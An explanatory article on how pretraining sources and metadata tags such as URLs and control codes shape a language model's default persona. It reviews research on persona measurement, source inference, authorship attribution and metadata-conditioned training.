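# How the sources of pretraining text, and the labels attached to them, shape a language model's default persona

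## What are pretraining data, source metadata and a default persona?

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An assistant that hasn't been asked to play a part still shows a fairly recognisable character, usually polite, orderly and careful, which researchers call its default persona. The underlying model learned from trillions of words that people wrote on recipe sites, in journals and on forums, and developers normally leave out the record of where each document came from. Research on how these sources and their labels shape the default persona is recent, and there is little direct evidence.

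### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A model reads text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of one. For a document of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how badly the model predicted one token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms); if it gave a probability of one hundredth, the token adds 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, politeness or authorship. Learning any pattern that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, including patterns in who is writing, where and for whom. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, who appears in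 memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") as well as in biographies. Standard training treats the memes and the biographies as equivalent samples.

Developers apply this procedure in stages, and few publish the data used in each one. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole family of its models. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary documents. The data mixture, which is the proportion of that text drawn from each source, differs from the proportions in the pool of cleaned text the team had gathered.

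| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the pretraining mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The team chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would produce a model that best predicts the text of benchmark tasks. They did not optimize for tone or values, so any effect the mixture has on an assistant's manner is a by-product.

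Midtraining came next, using 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, while others use it for the final part of pretraining. In both uses, midtraining is a short, late stage on selected data, before the model is trained as an assistant.

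A model that has been pretrained but not post-trained is called a base model. The label can mislead, because a base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. In Olmo 3, about 6% of the midtraining tokens were instructions with answers, and roughly another 8% were worked reasoning traces. An assistant-like character in a base model could therefore come from web text or from midtraining data.

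A base model continues documents. Given only a question, it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz. To make it act as an assistant, developers format the input as a transcript with a label before each speaker's turn, and the model writes the Assistant's turn. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that prompting alone can produce a rudimentary assistant, citing an early prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. Post-training makes this behaviour dependable. The Olmo 3 recipe first trains the model to imitate example answers, then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Throughout, the model still generates one token at a time, conditioned on the text so far.

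### One web page on its way into a training file

Most web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, an open repository of crawled pages. Common Crawl publishes each crawl in two main formats, one with the full HTML and request metadata and one with text only. Hugging Face, the company that released the FineWeb corpus, extracts its own text from the full version because it found the text-only version poorly suited to pretraining.

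The *FineWeb Datasheet* prints one complete record. On 15 October 2021 the crawler fetched a page from the British edition of the recipe site Allrecipes. What remains of the page is 69 tokens, in which somebody describes a "peanut flavoured cream thickened with egg yolks" and credits a chef called Tony with the crushed peanuts on top. Eight more fields stand beside the text:

- an identifier, the name of the crawl and the path of the raw file;
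- the URL and the time of the crawl;
- a language code, a classifier's confidence in it (0.95) and the token count.

The name of the dish, peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, appears in the URL but not in the text. No field gives the author or publication date. The only date is the day the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after someone wrote it.

Cleaning removes some of this provenance information and makes more of it unreliable. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and ended with 9.7 billion. They checked URLs against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. When near-identical pages appeared on several sites, they kept the most recently crawled copy, so the surviving URL may belong to a site that copied the text. They also cut long passages that recur across the corpus, many of them headers and footers, where sites tend to print their names. FineWeb's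 pipeline anonymises email addresses.

Developers add some labels while preparing the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times. They trained their quality classifier using collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, along with ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, as examples of good text. The web text that Olmo 3 was trained on most often therefore plausibly already leaned towards the voice of a helpful explainer, though they did not test this.

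In ordinary pretraining, the model trains only on the text field, and the URL stays in the file unused. Adding the URL to the start of the document during training is called metadata conditioning.

The text itself still contains traces of its origin. The recipe has British spelling and the chatty first person of a food site. A record in Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*, a selection of educational pages, opens with "No. 24; Updated March 2011" and an invitation to download a PDF, followed by advice to parents on when to seek professional help for a child. Its date field is empty, but a reader could guess that it came from an institutional leaflet and get the year right. *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a corpus with pages crawled in 2025, has the text in one column and the URL, language and crawl date in another. Few readers would need the URL to recognise one sample entry as advertising copy, since it says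 that a mahjong game with cute animals "will not leave anyone indifferent".

### Persona, default persona, and the model that writes them

Research in this area has used the word *persona* vaguely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of the process that generates the data, as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Behaviour can still vary with the situation. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, provided that their values stay the same and that persona and situation together predict what they do.

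On this definition personas matter to next-token prediction, since knowing the speaker makes the text easier to guess. Probability theory puts the point in one line. With z standing for the possible speakers,

p(next token | text so far) = Σ_z p(z | text so far) · p(next token | z, text so far)

An ideal predictor averages the continuations of the speakers who could have written the text so far, weighting each speaker z by p(z | text so far). Whether a trained network computes anything like this sum is an empirical question. When the text gives few clues to the speaker, the weights have to come from the model's training.

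A persona belongs to a speaker in a text, and the model writes the text. Marks and colleagues capitalize "the Assistant" to distinguish the character whose turns the model completes from the model itself. The Assistant is a character in roughly the way that Linda and David are when the same model continues a story about two rivals for a job. Saying that the Assistant values honesty describes the character and leaves open whether the network has values of its own. The same network can also write a dishonest character on request.

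The default persona is the persona a model shows when no instruction assigns it a role. This condition is hard to meet exactly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, sampled default behaviour partly with no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a chat) and partly with instructions such as "Respond as yourself". *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a chat with personality left unspecified as its baseline. Asking for a trait generally raised its score above that baseline, clearly for openness and neuroticism but less so for conscientiousness and agreeableness, perhaps because the default persona already scored high on those two. A base model given no prompt has no Assistant persona to default to. It could write any kind of document, so its "default" is closer to a distribution over voices.

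### How researchers measure a default persona

Researchers measure a model's persona with questionnaires from psychology, usually a Big Five inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from agreement with short statements. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), recent models generally scored higher than human respondents on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and their scores varied less. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed under a second prompt with the same meaning, while other models' scores changed more. The study ran the two prompts at different times, so changes in the deployed models may explain part of the difference.

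A bigger problem than unstable wording is that a model's answers may not predict its behavior. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models thirty times. He also had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The questionnaire passed the usual tests of internal reliability, but its average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise among the raters cannot explain this, because their ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even within the questionnaire,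 direct statements and short scenarios meant to measure the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that a model's self-reports predict its behaviour better when the questions name a specific behaviour. They looked within each of 11 models across varied settings, whereas Contreras had compared models with one another. Stated intentions and attitudes about a task correlated at about 0.40 with conduct in risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty tasks when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Big Five scores did not predict conduct. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy and persisted mainly for implicit bias, where it was reversed, so that the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid stereotypes,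 the more stereotyped its answers were. Much of the agreement within a conversation may therefore come from the model's earlier answers remaining in its input.

Forced choices avoid relying on a model's description of itself. Minder and colleagues use dilemmas in which, for example, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or keep the drug available. The researchers shuffle the order of the options and, because models may decline to choose, compare the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. This yields a preference even from a model that would have refused to choose in a free response, but it is doubtful how far such a preference belongs to the persona a user meets.

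The choices also depend on the task around them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same pairwise questions with no stated task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered country preferences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the sampling temperature. The broad ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. All five models leaned further towards the Global North with no stated task than they did on average, so the bare question is not a neutral midpoint. The researchers suspect that the shifts come from the mixed sources of pretraining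 text, but they trained no models to check.

A researcher can let the model write freely and score the text. Automatic classifiers do this with little effort, one trait at a time. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages from models with no prompt and scored them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on nearly two million human-labelled comments. Such a score covers insults and obscenity, so a polite text with alarming values would pass. Another language model can judge broader qualities, but it has its own biases. In Contreras's study, model judges and humans agreed moderately (0.51 on average), but the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. Contreras calls this gap suggestive because it rests on 25 models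 and one uncorrected test. If the gap holds, two automatic measures can agree with each other while both differ from human ratings.

Internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, offer a way round the model's answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, turn such patterns into a measuring scale. They average the activations while the model answers under a prompt that promotes a trait, under one that suppresses it and under a neutral one, which gives h₊, h₋ and h₀. The persona vector is v = h₊ − h₋, and the neutral prompt's position along it is

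c = ⟨h₀ − h₋, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩

A judge scores the answers under the two extreme prompts as s₊ and s₋, and the trait score is s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋), where c is the model's position between the two extremes. If the judged scores are 90 and 10 and c is 0.6, the trait score is 58. These scores change less under rewording than questionnaire scores do, but they still depend on the judge's biases and the choice of prompts. The method also cuts c off at 0 and 1, so the score can't show when a default is more extreme than the prompted extremes.

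Lu and colleagues used a similar method to map whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the main directions of variation. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of the first direction, near the evaluators and consultants and far from the bards and tricksters. It lay somewhere in the middle of the other directions. Conversations usually start at this default, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved the model away from it.

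In an ordinary chat, a language model's input is a transcript that ends where the Assistant should speak, with no source tag or role. The model learned to continue it from billions of documents, whose writers would have finished the turn in incompatible ways, and from a much smaller body of post-training data. What determines the character that appears by default?

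## Can a model tell which source a text resembles without being told?

A corpus stripped of its URLs is still a mixture of sources. Let s stand for a source, such as an encyclopedia or a forum, and p(s) for its share of the corpus. The probability of a text x is then

p(x) = Σ_s p(s) · p(x | s)

where p(x | s) is the probability that source s produces that text. After some context c, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from each source,

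p(s | c) = p(s) · p(c | s) / Σ_r p(r) · p(c | r)

and the best possible prediction of the next token is

p(next | c) = Σ_s p(s | c) · p(next | s, c)

The form is the same as for the sum over possible speakers, with sources in their place. Training rewards this prediction over any cruder one. If p is the true distribution of the next token after c and q is the model's, the expected loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

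H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A model that always weighted the sources by their overall shares, regardless of the clues in c, would have a higher loss wherever those clues change the prediction.

### An invented example

Suppose a corpus holds three kinds of text. All the figures here are made up.

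| Source | Share of the corpus | Rate of rude replies | Probability of the phrase "Thank you for contacting us" | Probability of the source after the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Forum | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Help desk | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

With no clue to the source, the chance that the next reply is rude is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 7.1%. Once the phrase has appeared, multiplying each source's share by the probability of the phrase in that source gives 0.0002, 0.0014 and 0.005, and dividing each by their total gives the last column. If the phrase carries no further information about rudeness within a source, the chance of a rude reply falls to about 2.5%. Most of that risk comes from the forum, which has about a fifth of the weight but twenty times the help desk's rate of rudeness. If the text certainly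 came from a help desk, the chance would be 0.5%.

A model that still predicted a 7.1% chance of a rude reply after this phrase would have an average loss of 0.138 on that prediction. Lowering the prediction to 2.5% would reduce the loss to 0.117.

The calculation describes how a good predictor behaves, but doesn't prove that the model stores a list of sources. A network could reach 2.5% by tracking something like "help desk", or by learning directly that polite replies follow this phrase, and the loss would be the same. The distinctions it learns also need not match websites. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) groups together all contexts that lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, and points out that a predictor doesn't need finer distinctions. Two help-desk sites with interchangeable text would fall into one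 group. A single newspaper site would fall into several if its articles and reader comments continue differently.

Riechers and colleagues tested the argument on small networks, for which they could calculate the ideal loss. In one experiment, each training sequence recorded the flips of one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, with no label identifying the coin. The networks' loss closely followed the calculated curve. On a fair coin, it rose at first, because an early head or tail is evidence for a biased coin, and then fell with more flips. With very many coins, the uncertainty that further flips could remove roughly halves each time the number of flips doubles. Riechers and colleagues expect language models to narrow down language, genre, author and attitude in a similar way, but their experiments used only artificial sequences. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025)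 also used only artificial sequences in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Their probes (small classifiers that read a network's activations) recovered the hidden grammar behind a text from a network trained without metadata.

### Using source cues

A model that adapts to a source may be unable to name it, much as a person can answer a formal letter formally without knowing which office sent it. Identifying the sources that its own writing resembles is a third ability. Evidence for one of these abilities is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

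Real text contains the clues a model would need to identify its source. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) fine-tuned a small network to sort passages by origin. It was right 98.25% of the time on six sources that included GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. It also reached 74.8% on C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three corpora that different teams had filtered from Common Crawl by similar methods, where guessing would give 33.3%. Two machine-learning researchers who tried to tell C4 from FineWeb were right 63% of the time, compared with about 88% for the network. Removing formatting such as line breaks and lists cut the network's accuracy to 72%, so formatting provided some of the clues.

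Mansour and Heckel trained this classifier on labelled passages, so its accuracy shows that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary language model uses them. The formula predicts that a model given almost no context will fall back on the shares p(s). In a second experiment, Mansour and Heckel gave single random tokens to two base models whose data mixtures were known, and classified 2,048 passages generated by each. The proportions roughly matched the training mixtures, except that the classifier mistook some Common Crawl text for C4, which is a subset of Common Crawl. Post-trained models given a lone token tend instead to reply as assistants, with something like "Hello, how can I help you?"

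Joshi, Rando and colleagues had earlier studied whether models pick up on the reliability of a source. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, that let a model learn one truthful persona covering many of them. The researchers gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions about common misconceptions and trained probes to predict whether its answer would be true. The best probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65% from the question alone, before Alpaca had written anything. A probe on the fixed instruction that preceded every question did no better than chance.

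Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers, which raised its truthfulness on factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. A truthful persona that spans topics would explain these results, but so might a learned tendency to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers moved the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

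To test where such a persona comes from, the same researchers trained small networks on equations written by invented agents, some more accurate than others. Probes predicted truthfulness better when some agents were reliable on every operator than when each agent was reliable on different ones. But every equation began with a token identifying its agent, so the networks had to group labelled sources, which is easier than inferring the source of untagged prose.

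In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured what share of the 25-character strings in each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. On one question set, ChatGPT's overlap rose from 32.8% to 37.0% with the most effective wording, and fell to 26.5% when the prompt asked for information from Reddit. Across models and question sets, the best wording increased overlap by 5% to 105% in relative terms. Similar prompts increased copying from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and from the US tax code. The effect was weak or absent in small models and in a larger one without instruction tuning. The models that responded to the prompts had connected the name of a source with its text, but these results don't show whether they could recognise the text without the name.

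Naming a genre can change a model's judgements as well as its wording. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, every model tested leaned further towards the Global South in a video script than it did on average. The prompt also named the kind of text in this case.

### Naming the source

The strongest evidence that models can name a source comes from a December 2026 preprint, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. One test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or the reviewers' identities, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

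Fable 5.2 correctly named the account that posted recent Reddit comments 31% of the time. Its accuracy was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year and 2% for people with none. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79% for one about the programming language C++ to 13% for one about anthropology.

Some of this success comes from content rather than style. Among public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Desai and colleagues also used 34 recent papers to test how often knowing the topic is enough to name an author. Given five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and a prompt that asked who wrote it. The last step changed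 the question as well as the amount of text, and papers can cite their authors' earlier work, so the rise from 53% to 76% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of style. Rewording has a clearer effect. After another model rewrote Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%.

Fable 5.2 was much better at identifying reviewers whose names were familiar to it. Desai and colleagues separately asked it to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it had rated 0 and 76% of those by people it had rated 3. This fits the idea that the ability comes from reading a person's other writing in pretraining. It doesn't establish that the models learned this without source tags, because outsiders cannot inspect their pretraining data, and all of the models had also gone through post-training.

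A model that fails to name a source may only need to reason for longer. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. A model that can name a source also tends to be better at imitating it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each one. Among accounts it rated familiar, it named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of those it had identified from real comments and 4% of those it had failed to identify. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might not find them convincing.

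These results are about authors. Comparable tests of whether a model can name the website or year a passage came from are harder to find.

### Knowing what one's own output resembles

A model's output carries measurable traces of its training sources. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three base models, each trained on a different web corpus, and ran it through a classifier trained only on the original corpora. The classifier identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the passages, close to its 89.76% on real text. Desai and colleagues found what may be a similar trace between assistants. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

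In both cases, something other than the model that wrote the text recognised the source. Even if a model read its own output and named the right source, it might only be using an ability that works on anyone's text. To show self-knowledge, it would have to identify the source more accurately than a second, equally capable model reading the same passage. No published experiment appears to test this directly.

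Researchers mostly use tools outside the model to trace its answers to training documents. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) trained nine open models further on a known set of documents, then ranked those documents by how likely they were to support each answer. The best ranker put the right document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. None of the methods compared uses the model's own account of where its answer came from.

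*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses models' own accounts of what influenced them, but for information in the prompt. In the experiments, a model receives a suggested answer and is then asked whether the suggestion influenced its reply. Among replies that adopted the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggestion predicted real influence with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87. The paper claims "accurate self-attribution, not introspection". This task is easier than identifying pretraining sources, because the suggestion is still in the model's input when it answers.

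Studies of introspection offer mixed support for trusting a model's reports about itself. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. In contrast, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that when models judged things such as whether a sentence was grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

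A model can also cite evidence that had little effect on its answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for human-written texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. An assistant's claim that it picked up its manner from textbooks or customer-service transcripts is therefore weak evidence about its training data.

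## How does training with source tags work, and what can a tag change?

A source tag gives a model directly what it would otherwise have to infer from the text. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling models through signals added during pretraining, illustrates the difference with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-like sentences can tip an ordinary model into writing like Reddit. A model that receives the source s as an input predicts

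p(next | text so far, s)

and no longer needs to weight the sources by p(s | text so far).

In the invented corpus described earlier, the phrase "Thank you for contacting us" lowered the chance of a rude reply from 7.1% to about 2.5%. A help-desk tag would lower it further, to 0.5%, while a forum tag would raise it to 10% despite the polite phrase. The tag is always correct during training, so the model isn't trained on tags that contradict the text. How it responds to a false or invented tag has to be tested.

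Information theory limits how much a tag can improve prediction directly. For an ideal predictor, the average loss that a tag c saves over a whole document x is the mutual information

I(x; c) = H(x) − H(x | c) ≤ H(c)

which cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag itself. With source shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, that uncertainty is 0.80, little more than the loss from a single token to which the model gave a probability of one half. Most of the saving would come in the opening words, before the text has given its source away. If such a tag does more than this for a real network, it must be changing what the network learns.

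### From control codes to web addresses

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that always began with a control code. The code usually named a source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a screaming woman and a spider under the Horror code, and a four-star product review under the Reviews code. Given "Anarchism is", it wrote a neutral definition under the Wikipedia code, but under the Books code it wrote as an advocate who calls anarchism "the only true and practical form of Socialism". The codes changed the speaker's voice and opinions as well as the subject, though these illustrative samples don't show how reliably the codes work.

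For one part of the corpus, the code was the page's full URL, and the model could write matching text even for URLs that did not exist. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN URLs that ended in "us-president-meets-british-pm" and differed only in the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

Bayes' rule also lets a researcher use CTRL to infer where a sentence might have come from, by scoring it under every code to see which source makes it most likely. The method matched the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet with Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. But it was fragile, and even removing a full stop could change the result. The top two matches for "Global warming is a lie." were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top two were a forum for simple explanations and one about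 science.

A tag can also affect how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described people they later tested the models on, and each of these facts appeared 100 times. The rest described so many other people that hardly anyone came up twice. This junk data cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of 2. The training data didn't label the token as a marker of useful facts, but the people described after it kept recurring, so memorising them lowered the training loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, but they did not test real domains and measured only knowledge.

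### MeCo, step by step

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary web text in a method they call MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). Each document begins with a line giving the domain of the site it came from, followed by a blank line and then the text. Every English Wikipedia article gets the same line, "URL: en.wikipedia.org".

The model reads the tag, but the loss counts only the document's own tokens:

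L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the tag and x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the document. In preliminary experiments, including the tag's tokens in the loss slightly lowered benchmark scores. Leaving them out also means that MeCo gives the model the source without training it to produce tags.

The first 90% of training uses tagged documents. The last 10%, called the cooldown, uses untagged documents and keeps the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. Without a cooldown, the model does much worse on untagged prompts.

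Developers of larger models have adopted a variant. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters whose training documents began with a readable string giving the content type, language, domain and source. Its developers first trained the model to predict this string along with the text. They later excluded the string from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use it.

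Gao and colleagues tested MeCo mainly on a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 on ten question-answering benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Ordinary training averaged 55.7 with the same number of tokens and took 240 billion to reach 56.7, so MeCo needed a third less data. The gain was uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 3.3 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) but fell by 1.6 on Social IQA (everyday social situations).

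The tag-trained model was no better at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on held-out documents was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training and 12.9 for the longer run. MeCo helps the model answer questions more than it helps it predict the next word of a web page.

Each figure comes from one training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues took an ordinary model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data, which gave average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This doesn't measure how much scores vary when models are trained from scratch. Still, MeCo scored higher than ordinary training on all three corpora they tried and at all four model sizes. The gain was only 0.2 points for the smallest, 600-million-parameter model, and 0.6 points for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

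### Why random strings help as much as real names

Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain with a fixed random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", so pages from one site still shared a tag but the tag had no readable meaning. The average was again 56.7. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, while using only the ending of the domain, such as "org", gave a smaller gain. Tags therefore seem to improve efficiency as long as they group related documents at a suitable level of detail.

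Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why grouping might help. The model may learn which groups are more useful to learn from, as in the experiment with invented biographies, or it may organise its representations of the corpus better without ranking the groups. They did not test either explanation.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar gain from URLs but could not reproduce MeCo's. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages. They used full URLs and left one in ten documents untagged throughout training, instead of saving the untagged documents for the end. With five worked examples in the prompt, URLs raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8, and the tagged model matched the ordinary one after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the averages were almost the same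 (46.9 and 46.7). Their run of MeCo scored 46.7 with five examples, no better than ordinary training. They mention differences in data, model and test software as possible reasons.

In the same experiments, neither quality scores nor labels for topic and format improved the average, and adding quality scores to the URLs removed the URLs' benefit. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), revised part of this, finding that the earlier labels had been too coarse. The averages below are for the same kind of model and data, with five worked examples.

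| Tag placed before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| End of the URL only | 46.9 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

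The figures for successful tags are averages over three random seeds, while the baseline is the same figure as in the earlier paper, so differences of a few tenths may not be meaningful.

The end of a URL often summarises the page. The Allrecipes URL, for example, named a dish that the surviving text did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think training loss falls faster with full URLs because the model can copy words from this summary in the tag. Using only the domain or only the ending gave a smaller gain than using the whole URL, which suggests that the two parts carry different information.

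The last row of the table suggests that grouping does not explain all of the benefit of tags. Five tokens that never change recovered part of the benefit, even though they cannot identify a source. The model learned to attend to them differently depending on the document's quality. It may have used the extra positions to store its own estimate of quality, in which case some of the gain credited to tags comes from having room for that estimate. Similar tests for topic and format found no clear pattern.

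The same study put tags after the documents and included them in the loss, which trains the model to predict a document's source from its text. This helped less on average than putting the tags first. Free-form topic and format labels that a model wrote still scored 47.3, but URLs scored only 46.8.

### Steering with a tag, real or invented

Users can also put a tag before their prompt. Gao and colleagues asked their tag-trained model questions with no worked examples, using two real domains as tags. One was 4chan, a group of message boards known for offensive posts, and the other was Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

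| Tag before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, most of the 7.3-point gap between the two tags comes from the trivia site's tag raising the score. The score falls by 1.1 points under the 4chan tag, which on its own could be chance, since a score near 55% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. However, all four benchmarks moved in the same direction.

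A trivia site's tag may improve a model's answers by indicating what kind of text to expect, rather than by making the model more knowledgeable. A bare question could open a forum thread or a homework complaint, while on a trivia site a short correct answer is likely to follow. This fits the finding that tags added much less when the prompt contained five worked examples, which give the same information about format.

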